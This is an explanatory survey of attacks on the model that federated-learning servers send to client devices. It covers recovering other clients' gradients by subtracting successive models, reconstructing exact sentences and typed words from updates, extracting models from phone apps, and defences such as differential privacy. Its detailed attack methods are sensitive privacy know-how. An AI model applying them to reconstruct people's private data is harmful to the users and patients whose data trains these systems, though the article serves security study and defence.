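# Attacks on the Global Model as It Is Sent to Client Devices in Federated Learning

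## How the global model reaches devices, and who can interfere

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. A central server keeps the shared model, called the *global model*, and sends copies to *clients*, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the resulting change, called the *client update*. The server combines the updates into a new global model and sends that to clients. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), and Google later used it in its Gboard phone keyboard.

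The usual argument for federated learning is that raw data never leaves the client. But in the *download step*, the server sends the global model to many client devices that its operator does not control. Anyone who can read the model as it arrives learns about it and sometimes about the data used to train it. If they can change the model, they can also influence what the client computes from its private data.

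### One round of training

Training proceeds in *rounds*. In the template that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give for phone-scale systems, a round goes like this:

1. Client selection: the server samples from the clients that are eligible at that moment. A phone might check in only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. Download: the selected clients fetch the current model weights and a training program.
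3. Local training: each client runs the program on its own data and computes an update.
4. Upload: the clients report back, and the server may ignore stragglers once enough have done so.
5. Aggregation: the server combines the updates and applies the result to the global model.

Avent and colleagues say that training a model typically takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days, with 50 to 5,000 devices in each round. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019), which describes Google's production system, gives the example of Gboard's next-word predictor. This network of about 1.4 million parameters converged after 3,000 rounds and five days of training on text from 1.5 million users. Each round took two to three minutes, so a new version of the model went out to a new set of phones about that often.

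The arithmetic of a round is short. Write θ(t) for the parameters of the global model at round t. In the simpler of the two basic schemes, FedSGD, client k computes the gradient of its average loss F_k on its own data, at the parameters it has just received:

g_k(t) = ∇F_k(θ(t))

If client k holds n_k examples and the participating clients hold n between them, the server forms the weighted average

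G(t) = Σ_k (n_k / n) · g_k(t)

and takes one step against it, with a learning rate η that sets the size of the step:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηG(t)

In the other scheme, FedAvg, each client makes E passes over its data in batches of B examples, taking E · n_k / B local steps before it replies. A client with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes takes 240 steps. Each client then returns its updated parameters θ_k(t+1), and the server averages them, again weighted by n_k / n. The formula above still describes the round if ηG(t) stands for the weighted average of the changes θ(t) − θ_k(t+1). With a single pass and the whole local dataset as one batch, FedAvg reduces to FedSGD. The extra local work is meant to reduce communication, and McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronised gradient descent.

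The gradient g_k(t) depends on both the client's data and the weights θ(t) that the client received. Whoever sets θ(t) therefore decides at which point the client evaluates its gradient, which makes altered weights useful for extracting data. Avent and colleagues note that even without any alteration, someone who knows the previous model and one user's gradient can in some cases infer a training example.

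Averaging depends on a common starting point. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged their parameters. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random values, but when they had started from the same values, it had a lower loss on the full training set than either original network. FedAvg therefore relies on every client in a round receiving the same θ(t), but its formulas give clients no way to check that they have.

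### What the server sends down

A client needs the model's parameters, its architecture (which operations the network performs, in what order) and instructions for training. In Google's system these come as two objects. The *checkpoint* holds the current parameters and any other state. The *plan* holds the computation graph, the criteria for choosing training examples from the app's store on the phone, and directions on batching and the number of passes over the data. Bonawitz and colleagues found that the server sends more data than it receives. Each phone downloads the model and a plan of about the same size, but uploads only an update, which compresses better.

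Attack papers differ over which of these parts they let the attacker change, which affects how much their results prove. *No More Guessing* (2026), for example, studies a server that modifies the parameters but cannot add layers, rewire them or swap activation functions. An attacker who can also rewrite the architecture or the plan has a much easier task, but a client could in principle notice those changes by comparing the structure with the one it expected. Modified parameters are less conspicuous because parameters change every round anyway.

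Google's server accepts a plan for deployment only if it comes from auditable, peer-reviewed code, passes its tests in simulation, uses a safe amount of memory and other resources, and runs in an emulator on every software version it is meant to support. These checks protect phones from engineers' mistakes but offer little protection against someone who controls the server, because they take place on the server.

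### Training copies and released copies

The model reaches devices on two different occasions. During training, a small sample of clients receives an intermediate version, trains it, and has no further use for it. Users never see its predictions, because a half-trained or badly configured model may predict poorly. (Some versions also go to clients that take no part in training and only measure the model's quality on their own data.)

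After training, the finished model goes through manual quality checks, live comparison with its predecessor on some devices, and a staged rollout that lets the operator withdraw it if it behaves badly. Avent and colleagues observe that this process is usually the same for a model trained in a data centre. Training a model for phones typically involves between 100,000 and 10 million devices, but the finished model may go to hundreds of millions, so most devices that receive it may never have helped train it.

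An operator can also keep the finished model on its own servers and let users query it. Users then have *black-box* access, meaning they can submit inputs and see outputs. Releasing a copy to a phone gives anyone who fully controls the phone *white-box* access, meaning they have the model's parameters and architecture. A query service avoids this at release, but it doesn't protect the copies sent to devices during training.

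Avent and colleagues use *cross-device* for federations of phones or sensors, which can reach 10 billion clients, and *cross-silo* for federations of organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. A phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, and it carries nothing over from earlier rounds. A hospital in a cross-silo federation is almost always available, the server can address it by name, and it can take part in every round. It therefore collects a long series of global models, which gives it more to infer from and lets it compare a suspicious model with earlier ones.

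In *Threats to Federated Learning*, Lyu, Yu and Yang (2020) distinguish business from consumer participants in nearly the same way, and expect attacks that need heavy computation to come mainly from businesses. Their expectation seems right for attacks that have to run on a phone, but it is weaker for attacks on the model itself, because anyone who can copy the model off a phone can work on it with other hardware.

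### Why the step is exposed

Encryption can protect the global model in transit, but a client has to decrypt it before it can compute a gradient. Avent and colleagues describe a decentralised design that encrypts the model and gives the key only to participants, so the public cannot read the model but every participant can. Lyu and colleagues conclude that broadcasting the model exposes it to any malicious client. Defenders therefore have to account for attackers who can use the parameters to craft misleading inputs.

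Clients also tend to trust the parameters they receive. The threat model in *No More Guessing* assumes that clients apply them "without verification" and then send their updates. The paper does not survey deployed systems, so it does not show how many real clients perform some check. A useful check is hard to design because a client does not know what the correct parameters for the round should be, as they depend on updates from clients it cannot see.

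Federated learning is designed to run the model where private data is stored. On a phone, the plan queries the app's store of examples. McMahan and colleagues point out that for a keyboard, the potential training data is everything the user types, including passwords and messages.

### Five positions for an attacker

Surveys differ on where to place the download step. *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats "global model broadcasting" as a separate stage. Its summary table lists the server as the only actor at that stage and the cloud and the network as the places open to attack, although its text also mentions a "middleman" who tampers with traffic between server and clients. The other surveys do not give the download its own stage. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (Moore, Imteaj and colleagues, 2023)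 lists "parameter upload and download" as one phase. *Federated Learning Attacks and Defenses* (Chen, Gui and colleagues, 2022) places the malicious server at the creation of the initial model and discusses theft and tampering in transit under local training. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025), which reviews more than 200 papers, sorts security attacks by whether they take effect during training or during later use of the model.

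Sorting attacks by stage works badly here because many parties handle the same model file, both during training and at release. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* sorts them by actor. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) sorts them by vulnerable component, with separate entries for the malicious server, the man in the middle and the eavesdropper. Five attacker positions are enough to describe the download step.

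The server's operator, or an intruder who has gained the same control, is best placed to interfere with the global model. Lyu and colleagues note that the server can control what participants see of the global parameters. It can also corrupt the model before sending it. *PRoVeFL* (2026) lists several ways to do this, including skewing weights for particular clients, discarding updates from honest clients, and favoring colluding ones. A *malicious server* departs from the protocol in such ways, whether its operator or an intruder is responsible. An *honest-but-curious* server follows the protocol and only tries to infer private data from what it sees.

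Encryption limits what an attacker on the network between server and client can do. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) warns that attackers can intercept weights in transit, most effectively when the traffic is unencrypted. Google's system encrypts all network traffic, and *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) assumes encrypted channels for all client-server communication. When encryption is set up correctly, a network attacker can do much less than the surveys' lists of threats suggest.

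A participating client receives the global model in every round it joins. It can alter the copies sent to other clients only indirectly, through its own update. Some attackers can use that update to plant a *backdoor*, hidden behaviour that the model shows only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

Controlling a device is a separate position from being a client attacker, although Avent and colleagues merge the two for the training phase by defining the client attacker as anyone with root access (full administrative control) to a client device. The attacker may be the device's owner, a thief or malware, and the device may hold a released model without ever having trained one. A partial compromise may allow only queries to the model, while a full compromise exposes its parameters.

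The last position belongs to a third party that hosts or relays model files, such as a storage provider or a delivery network. Li and colleagues allow for the server itself to be a third-party computing centre, which would then have all the powers of the first position. A party that only relays files has fewer powers, but encryption does not protect the file from the relay if the encrypted connection ends there.

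| Position | What it can read | What it can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Server operator or intruder in the server | Every version of the model; each client update, or only the sum under secure aggregation | Parameters, architecture and training instructions, for all clients or for some; the way updates combine |
| Someone on the network | Model and updates if unencrypted; otherwise mainly the timing and volume of traffic | Content if the channel lacks protection; otherwise it can still delay or block delivery |
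| Participating client | The global model in each round it joins | Its own update, and through it later global models |
| Someone who controls a device | Models on the device, and the private data beside them; after a partial compromise perhaps only the model's outputs | The local copy, and the client update if the device takes part in training |
| Third-party host or relay | The files it stores or forwards, unless the sender has encrypted them for the device | The file or version it delivers, unless the device can detect the change |

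*Secure aggregation* is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the client updates. In Google's version, phones mask their updates before uploading them, then reveal just enough secret information for the server to unmask the total. The protocol is not applied to the global model that the server sends to clients.

A *digital signature* is a value that the holder of a secret key computes from a file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the key's holder approved the file and that it is unchanged. The signature does not hide the file's content or prevent the key holder from signing a harmful model.

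A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), such as Intel's SGX or Arm's TrustZone, is a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine and from its administrator. It can also use remote attestation to prove to another machine which code it is running. Avent and colleagues caution that this proof only identifies the program, so someone still has to show that the program protects privacy.

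## What a participant can learn from successive global models

A client that receives the global model in two consecutive rounds can subtract the earlier version from the later one to recover the server's update, which derives from the private data of every client in that round. An honest-but-curious client can do this undetected because the calculation runs entirely on its own machine.

### From two models to the other clients' gradient

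In FedSGD the server computes θ(t+1) = θ(t) − ηG(t), so anyone who holds both models and knows the learning rate η can solve for the average gradient:

G(t) = (θ(t) − θ(t+1)) / η

Suppose that c clients took part and the server weighted them equally. Then cG is the sum of their gradients. The attacker knows its own gradient g, so it subtracts g from the sum and divides by the number of clients left:

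R = (cG − g) / (c − 1)

The *residual* R is the average gradient of the other clients. If the server weights clients by dataset size and the attacker's share is w, the formula becomes R = (G − wg) / (1 − w).

If one parameter falls from 1.00 to 0.94 in a round with three clients and η = 0.1, then G = 0.06 / 0.1 = 0.6, and the three gradients add up to 1.8. If the attacker's own gradient was 0.3, the other two add up to 1.5, so their average is R = 0.75. The attacker cannot tell from this average whether those gradients were 0.75 each or, say, 0.2 and 1.3. But the same calculation works for every parameter in the network, and millions of averages contain far more information than one.

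With only two clients, R = 2G − g, which is exactly the other client's gradient. Two hospitals that train a model together this way reveal their gradients to each other in every round. In a larger federation, all clients but one can recover the remaining client's gradient by pooling their own gradients and subtracting them from the total.

The attacker has to know η and c, or guess them. *A Data-Free Membership Inference Attack on Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) applies the same subtraction to an intercepted upload, with an assumed learning rate of 0.01, and its attack still works. A wrong guess multiplies G by a constant, which doesn't change the gradient's direction. It probably hurts a participating client more than an interceptor, because the client then subtracts its own gradient at the wrong scale.

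Under FedAvg, the subtraction gives the average change in the other clients' parameters. Each client's change is the sum of gradient updates from many local steps, computed at parameter values the attacker never sees, so the training data is harder to reconstruct.

A hospital that joins every round always holds two consecutive models, but a phone rarely does. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for one English-language Gboard training run. In its first 5,000 rounds, each round used 6,500 phones, and at least 561 rounds passed before the same phone took part again. The difference between the two models that such a phone received therefore mixes about 3.6 million contributions. An attacker would do better with enough phones to have one in each of two successive rounds.

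The residual also helps a client that wants to corrupt the model. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* points out that client updates change little from round to round once training has nearly converged. The client can therefore use the last round's residual to predict what the others will send next and craft an update that cancels it.

### Why secure aggregation does not help, and what an eavesdropper gets

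Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the clients' gradients, which the server needs to compute θ(t+1) before sending it to clients. This sum is also what the attacker wants. A participating client can learn slightly more about the other clients than an honest-but-curious server can, because it can subtract its own gradient from the sum.

Soon after Google proposed its secure aggregation protocol, Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017) objected in *Deep Models Under the GAN* that its security model treated Google as the only adversary and left out users who attack other users. In its blog series on federated learning, NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes more generally between *input privacy*, which protects the updates that go into the computation, and *output privacy*, which limits what the resulting model reveals. Secure aggregation provides input privacy, but each new global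 model is an output, so secure aggregation does not limit what the model reveals to participants.

The client still cannot tell which other participant a piece of information came from, because clients see only aggregates. Partly for this reason, Wang, Song and colleagues (2018) designed the attack in *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* for a malicious server. This protection is weaker for text, where a recovered email may contain its author's name.

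An eavesdropper on the network who reads θ(t) and θ(t+1) can compute the average gradient G but has no gradient of their own to subtract from it. If there are two clients, the eavesdropper gets only the average of their gradients, whereas either client could recover the other's gradient exactly. An eavesdropper who can also read a client's upload gets that client's update directly. Properly configured encryption prevents an eavesdropper from reading the models or the uploads, but it does not stop a participating client from computing G.

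### Recovering sentences from the residual

*Gradient inversion* means reconstructing training data from a gradient or a client update. Most of this work assumes that the attacker is the server and can see one client's gradient. In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) instead recover whole sentences from the residual R. They study language model fine-tuning in which every client updates all of the model's parameters.

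Earlier methods had a fairly sharp limit on the number of tokens they could handle. A language model splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's *hidden dimension*. DAGER, the strongest earlier attack, checks whether a candidate token's vector lies in the space that the gradient spans. Once the batch contains about d tokens, the gradient can span the whole space, in which case every candidate passes. An average over several clients easily covers more than d tokens.

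The new attack begins by listing the tokens that occur anywhere in the other clients' text. The model's input embedding is a table with one row per token, and a training sentence produces a gradient only in the rows for the tokens it contains. The attacker lists the tokens whose rows have non-zero gradients. In one test, this found 866 of 921 tokens with no false positives.

Next it has to put the tokens in order. It uses a beam search, which keeps a few promising partial sentences, extends each with every token on the list, and keeps the best results. Part of the score is how fluent the model finds the sentence. The rest comes from the output layer, which also has one row per token. If the model reads a prefix x and computes the final internal vector h(x), and the true next token is y, then the gradient of the loss for the row of token v is

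(p(v | x) − 1[v = y]) · h(x)

where p(v | x) is the probability that the model gave to v, and 1[v = y] is 1 for the true next token and 0 otherwise. The factor is negative only for the true next token. The negated row for a token therefore contains h(x) for every prefix that the token followed in the private text, plus a background term that the attack mostly filters out. The attacker runs its own partial sentence through the model and checks whether the resulting vector points along the negated row. Without this signal, recovery in the standard test fell from 100 sentences to none. Without the fluency score it fell to 48.

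Most of the candidates are still wrong, so the attacker verifies each one by computing the gradient it would have produced and comparing that with the residual, token by token, at both the input embedding and the output of the model's first block. If the sentence was in the training data, the gradient should match the residual in both places at the same scale β. The attack accepts a candidate only if at least three tokens match, their scales agree, and one of the matching tokens is near the end of the sentence, which rules out fragments.

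The comparison at the first block relies on a *parallel-residual* design, in which a block's attention and feed-forward parts process the same input in parallel. In the first block, the feed-forward part's activation therefore depends only on the token, so the attacker can recompute it and solve a least-squares problem with one unknown vector per distinct token. Repeated tokens add no unknowns, so the method can work beyond the old limit.

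Finally, the attacker subtracts what it has found. With R₀ as the original residual and ∇L(x; θ) as the gradient that sentence x produces, it computes

R ← R₀ − Σ β(x) · ∇L(x; θ)

over all sentences recovered so far, and starts again on what is left. Shrikanth and colleagues call this *peeling*. In the standard test the first pass found 51 sentences, and seven more productive passes found another 49.

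### How strong the result is

The main experiments use Pythia-160M, Pythia-410M and GPT-J-6B, whose hidden dimensions are 768, 1,024 and 4,096. The private text comes from film reviews (SST-2), Enron emails and PubMed medical papers. Between 4 and 32 clients contribute to the residual, with 8 to 128 sentences each, totaling 256 to 65,536 tokens. When the number of tokens in the aggregate is at most four times the hidden dimension, Shrikanth and colleagues recover up to 80.2% of sentences exactly. They report 100% precision, meaning every sentence the attack accepted was real. The Enron sentences recovered from one update included names, phone numbers and a street address.

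The attack also requires little computation. On a single A100 graphics processor, the smallest configuration took 34 to 69 seconds, and one with 1,024 tokens took 11 to 19 minutes. Any hospital or bank that can fine-tune such a model has enough computing power to run the attack.

DAGER and two other earlier attacks recovered no exact sentences, but this comparison exaggerates the new attack's advantage. DAGER cannot recover a sentence's last token in this kind of training, so even a sentence it otherwise recovers in full does not count as exact. On measures that give partial credit, the new attack still scored higher in almost all settings.

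Recovery falls as the aggregate includes more data. With 512 short film-review sentences, the attack recovered about 43% when they came from many clients and 41% when they came from four, so the total number of sentences seems to matter more than the number of clients. Recovery approached zero in the largest aggregates. The 100% precision also did not hold on Enron text, where it dropped to 80% for sequences of 64 tokens and 67% for sequences of 96.

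The table shows variations on the standard test, in which four clients each contribute 32 film-review sentences of up to 16 tokens, 128 in total.

| Variation | Sentences recovered exactly, of 128 |
|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, plain average of gradients | 100 |
| Average weighted by dataset size | 101 |
| Gradient clipping | 100 |
| Gaussian noise, at every level tested | 0 |
| Server uses the FedAdam optimiser | 0 |
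| GPT-2, with a reduced version of the attack | 1 |

FedAdam rescales each parameter's step, so the difference between two models is no longer proportional to the gradient. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for FedAdam might still succeed.

GPT-2 lacks the parallel-residual design, and its shared table for input and output hides the list of tokens. Across three datasets and four configurations, the reduced attack accepted 57 of more than 2,200 sentences, and 38 of those 57 were exact. It also recovered 7 of 32 sentences from Mistral-7B, which is larger and also lacks the parallel-residual design. Shared tables are standard in small models made for devices, so the models that phones are most likely to train are among those least vulnerable to this attack.

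The derivation's most important assumption is that every client returns one raw gradient, computed at θ(t). The paper calls this FedAvg, but other work calls it FedSGD. The paper also reports unchanged recovery across 20 FedAvg configurations with different numbers of local steps and different learning rates, which is hard to reconcile with the derivation unless the local steps were so small that the parameters hardly moved. The attack is therefore well supported for organisations that exchange single gradients, but much less so for clients that train at length between rounds.

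### Membership, properties and generated examples

Much earlier attacks already let clients draw less exact conclusions from the global model. Hitaj and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network, the discriminator, classifies as real. The malicious client used the global model as the discriminator, so its generator improved as the global model learned from the victim's data. The client could also label the generated images as a different class and train on them, which made the victim's device reveal more detail in its next updates.

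Wang and colleagues list three weaknesses of this attack: it yields typical examples of a class rather than the actual training images, it changes the architecture of the shared model, and averaging over many clients dilutes the attacker's influence. A typical example can still be a serious leak if the class contains only images of one person's face. *Local Layer-wise Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2026) still uses a GAN-equipped client as its threat model.

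*Membership inference* means determining whether a particular record was in the training data, and *property inference* means finding traits of the data that are unrelated to the model's task. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (Melis, Song and colleagues, 2018) showed that a participant can do both. The attacker could detect specific locations in other clients' data and tell when a certain person first appeared in the photos used to train a gender classifier. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (2018) extended the study of such attacks to white-box access, both for attackers who only observe and for those who interfere with training.

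Newer membership attacks track how the global model changes over time. *United We Defend* (2026) evaluates seven attacks, one of which measures how quickly the loss and confidence on a record change across rounds. The attack itself needs no training, and a client that keeps its old copies of the global model can compute these rates. In *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025), a client manipulates its own updates and uses the resulting changes in the global model to reconstruct other clients' data. A client that the server excludes can rejoin under another identity.

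An attacker may need only one global model. Large language models memorise some of their training text, and in *Simple Yet Effective* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a participant prompted the shared model with phrases from its own documents. If one hospital's records introduce a patient's address with a certain phrase, another hospital's probably do too. The attack recovered up to 56.6% of the personal details that occurred only in the victim's data. It also works on a finished model, so a defence has to cover the final release as well as the rounds before it.

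### Limiting the leak with differential privacy

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what is released. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With a small ε and a tiny δ, an observer would see nearly the same distribution of models whether or not that person took part. The guarantee covers the attacks above only if the output includes every model that clients receive, not just the last one. It then holds for anything an attacker computes from those models, including G and R, no matter how many other clients help.

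In the simplest version, each client scales its update down to length C if it is longer than that. The server adds up the clipped updates, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every parameter, where z is the *noise multiplier*, and divides by the number of clients c. The noise becomes part of θ(t+1), so an attacker who subtracts two successive models gets the average gradient plus noise of size zC/c in each parameter. Clipping is needed to know how much noise is enough, but it hides nothing by itself, which is consistent with its failure to stop Shrikanth and colleagues' attack. They don't report how the noise in their test affected the model's accuracy.

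How well the guarantee protects a client depends on whether it covers single records or all of a user's data. Hitaj and colleagues objected that earlier proposals protected only single records, which leaves a client with hundreds of similar photos exposed. Google protects whole users, so adding or removing all of one user's examples should leave the learned parameters statistically almost the same (*Private Federated Learning in Gboard*, 2023). Even this does not hide information that many users share. If a thousand people type the same phone number, a model can learn it without depending much on any one of them.

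Google mostly reports its guarantees as ρ, the privacy parameter in a variant called zero-concentrated differential privacy. A smaller ρ again means stronger privacy. Google's first production model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish model for Gboard in 2022, had ρ = 0.81. Google Research's *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* gives the equivalent as ε = 8.9 with δ = 10⁻¹⁰. In a talk of the same name, Xu describes ε = 10 as reasonable and ε = 1 as strong when δ is small. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than twenty Gboard models had been trained with ρ between 0.2 and 2.

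These models are trained with DP-FTRL, which correlates the noise across rounds so that some of it cancels out. DP-FTRL does not need the server to pick phones uniformly at random, which a server cannot do when phones come and go. *A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (2024) improved the trade-off between privacy and accuracy on four production tasks by correlating the noise differently.

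Daly and colleagues report the most recent figures, which are ρ = 0.641 for Gboard's production English model and ρ = 0.215 for a model from Google's new training system. A standard conversion, ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), gives ε of at most about 8.3 and 4.7 for the same δ as before. The production model's privacy guarantee is therefore reasonable by Xu's standard, and neither model's is close to strong. In a live test with 3.5 million devices per group, typing speed and the rate at which users changed Gboard's suggestions were about the same across groups. Both models had differential privacy, so the test does not measure how much accuracy Gboard loses compared with training without noise.

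### Larger cohorts and fewer releases

Since the noise in the average is zC/c, a round with more clients can have the same privacy with less damage to the model. With the same noise multiplier, a federation of ten hospitals gets 650 times as much noise in its average as a round of 6,500 phones. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* describes small populations as a challenge for model quality, but the residual also reveals most in small federations. A group of hospitals might protect individual patients instead of whole hospitals, which takes less noise, but then a participant could still learn facts about another hospital's patients as a group.

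Larger rounds have limits too. Daly and colleagues calculate that, for a fixed total amount of work, the signal-to-noise ratio improves as rounds get larger, but drops suddenly whenever the schedule requires some device to take part one more time, because the noise must then cover the extra participation. Each further increase in round size also speeds up learning by less.

Sending out fewer versions of the model also makes the subtraction less useful. If recipients see only every tenth model, the difference between two of them adds up ten rounds of gradients, computed at ten different sets of parameters. Ordinary federated learning cannot skip releases, because clients need the current model to train on. In Google's new system, phones upload their training data in encrypted form and the training runs in trusted execution environments on the server, so phones no longer receive the intermediate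 models. Skipping releases does not by itself lower the reported ρ, because the usual accounting for DP-FTRL already assumes that an attacker sees every round.

If a training run crashed and restarted with fresh noise, it could release the same round twice, and an observer could average the two versions to cancel part of the noise. Daly and colleagues give the example of a program that publishes a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. Their system lets the program resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier, so it cannot publish round 200 again.

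## What can be taken from a device that holds the model

Anyone who controls a device can copy the global model from it. If the device has also trained the model, the attacker can take the trained copy too and compare it with the one the server sent, which reveals part of the user's data.

Every phone that receives a released model holds the same parameters, so an attacker who only wants those can install the app on their own phone and extract them there. The locally trained copy exists only on the victim's device. To reach it, an attacker needs either malware with enough privileges to read another app's files or memory, or physical possession of a phone they can unlock. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, likewise consider it practical for attackers to observe a running model on their own device, and consider the ability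 to do so on someone else's a stronger assumption.

### Files, memory and physical signals

A model stored on a device is usually a file in one of a few standard formats with recognisable names or markers. Encrypting the file protects it only until the app uses it. *SoK: All You Need to Know About On-Device ML Model Extraction* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacker's reasoning that a plaintext copy eventually has to load into memory, however many times the developer has encrypted the model. Someone with full control of the phone can intercept the function that loads the model and save its input. This also works if the app downloads the model for each use and never stores it.

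Some developers compile the model into the app's machine code, which leaves no separate file to find. Decompilers such as *NeuroDeX* (2025) target models in this form.

An attacker who cannot read the memory may still learn about the model from the device's power consumption, electromagnetic emissions, timing or processor cache. Many of these side-channel attacks recover only the architecture, which a federated client already knows, but some also recover weights. *SoK: Neural Network Extraction Through Physical Side Channels* reports practical limitations of such attacks and confirms them on a commercial accelerator chip. For an ordinary phone app, copying the model file or the memory is much easier.

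### How well apps protect their models

The largest count comes from *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), which collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine learning models on the device. Of these, 602 (41%) did not encrypt their models, so anyone could get them by downloading and unpacking the app.

To detect encryption, Sun and colleagues measured the entropy of each model file, meaning how unpredictable its bytes are. Encrypted files come very close to the maximum of 8 bits per byte, while unencrypted models typically fall between 3.5 and 7.5. On Google Play, 26% of the machine learning apps had encrypted models, compared with 66% in the larger Chinese store. A smaller study from 2019, which Nayan and colleagues summarise, extracted 211 models from 16,500 apps and found that only 19.2% of them were encrypted.

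Sun and colleagues then tried to defeat the encryption. They ran apps on their own phones and used a standard instrumentation tool to save large blocks of memory, usually just before the app released them. They could trigger the machine learning feature in only 29 of 82 apps, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They recovered decrypted models from 18 of the 29, or 62%. (The paper prints 66%, which does not match its counts.) Because developers often buy models from the same few suppliers, those 18 models affected 347 apps.

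The encrypted apps aren't a random sample, because the researchers favoured popular models when they chose from the Chinese stores. But they kept the attack simple on purpose, and a more persistent attacker would probably have got further. Of the 12 vendors they warned, five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware support to encrypt its models securely.

The problem still appears in more recent work. *NeuroDeX* reports that an automated tool called DeMistify could extract models from apps and run 82.73% of them. *Breaking SafetyCore* (Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine, 2025) found the model of a Google image-screening service stored unencrypted on a Pixel 6 phone.

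Most of these apps have no known connection to federated learning. Huang and colleagues note that research on phone models has covered only finished models that make predictions, not training on the device. A model in training should be at least as exposed, because the phone has to both hold its parameters in memory and change them. In one direct example, researchers at Trinity College Dublin extracted Gboard's next-word model from the app.

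### What the trained copy reveals about the user

*Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) uses the extracted model to study how a user's typing changes it. The paper's attack needs only θ(t), the model the phone received, and θ_k(t+1), the same model after training on the phone. The paper assumes that the attacker is an honest-but-curious server, but the phone itself also holds both copies at the end of local training.

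Gboard's model has a vocabulary of 9,502 words. For each position i in the text, it gives every word v a probability p_i(v) of coming next. The output layer also has one bias parameter b_v per word, which makes that word more or less likely everywhere. If the user typed v a total of n(v) times, the gradient of the loss J for that bias is

∂J/∂b_v = Σ_i p_i(v) − n(v)

As in Shrikanth and colleagues' attack, the gradient of a word's bias is positive if the user never typed the word and normally negative if they did. One training step changes each bias by −η times its gradient, so the biases of typed words normally go up and all the others go down. The attacker subtracts the earlier model from the later one and lists the words whose biases rose. This can miss a very common word if the model's predicted probability for it was at least as high as its frequency in the user's text.

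Suliman and Leith give the example of a phone that trains on the single sentence "learning online is not so private" with a learning rate of 0.001. The biases of exactly those six words moved in the revealing direction, each by 0.00099 to 0.001. The change for "learning" was 0.000995, which means that the model had given the word a total probability of only about 0.005 across the whole sentence. (The paper prints the changes as negative, which is right for the received model minus the trained one.)

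The signs don't show the order of the words, so the attack gets that from the trained model. It starts a sentence with one of the recovered words, asks the model for the most likely next word among the recovered ones, and continues until the sentence is complete. This gives one candidate sentence per word, which is far too many. The attack ranks them by how much less surprising each became through training:

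score(x) = (S(x; θ(t)) − S(x; θ_k(t+1))) / S(x; θ(t))

Here S(x; θ) is the sum of −log p over the words of sentence x. The top-ranked sentences are the attacker's reconstruction. Suliman and Leith keep as many sentences as the phone trained on, a number a real attacker would have to know or guess.

### How far the Gboard result carries

Suliman and Leith used a real model but simulated the users' typing with 16 to 256 four-word sentences from a collection of American text messages. Word recovery stayed high regardless of the number of passes over the data, and training in batches of 32 made little difference. Sentence recovery depended much more on the set-up. It improved as the number of passes rose from 50 to 100 to 1,000, and a model trained for that long on so few sentences would almost memorise them. After a single gradient step, the attack sometimes produced good sentences if the attacker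 first exaggerated the difference between the two models. This is strong evidence that an attacker can recover the words a user typed, but weaker evidence that they can recover whole messages.

The vocabulary also hides some of the most sensitive words, because any word outside its 9,502 entries, such as an unusual surname, becomes the same "unknown" token before training. Suliman and Leith suggest that choosing the dictionary more carefully could be a useful defence.

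They also claim that noise added on the phone is ineffective, but their tests support this only in part. With noise added at every training step, the attack listed about 600 words after 1,000 passes, of which only about 300 were real. The values for real words had changed more than those for false ones, so dropping the words with the smallest changes removed most of the false ones, even at a noise level of σ = 0.1. However, their training procedure multiplies the noise by the learning rate of 0.001, so each step added very little. When they added noise once to the finished parameters, word recovery after FedAvg training dropped sharply once σ reached 0.01. They did not calibrate either kind of noise to a privacy guarantee, so the experiment does not show that differential privacy with a small ε would fail.

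In 2022 Suliman and Leith knew of no real deployment of secure aggregation. In June 2023 *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* described how Google had added both secure aggregation and differential privacy to Gboard. Xu and colleagues reported the same year that all of Gboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees, and that future launches of its neural language models would require them. With secure aggregation, an honest-but-curious server no longer sees an individual phone's trained model, so it cannot subtract the global model it sent from the one the phone trained.

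Neither measure stops an attacker who can read the phone's memory during training from finding both models. Google's newer system removes the pair from the phone because it trains on servers.

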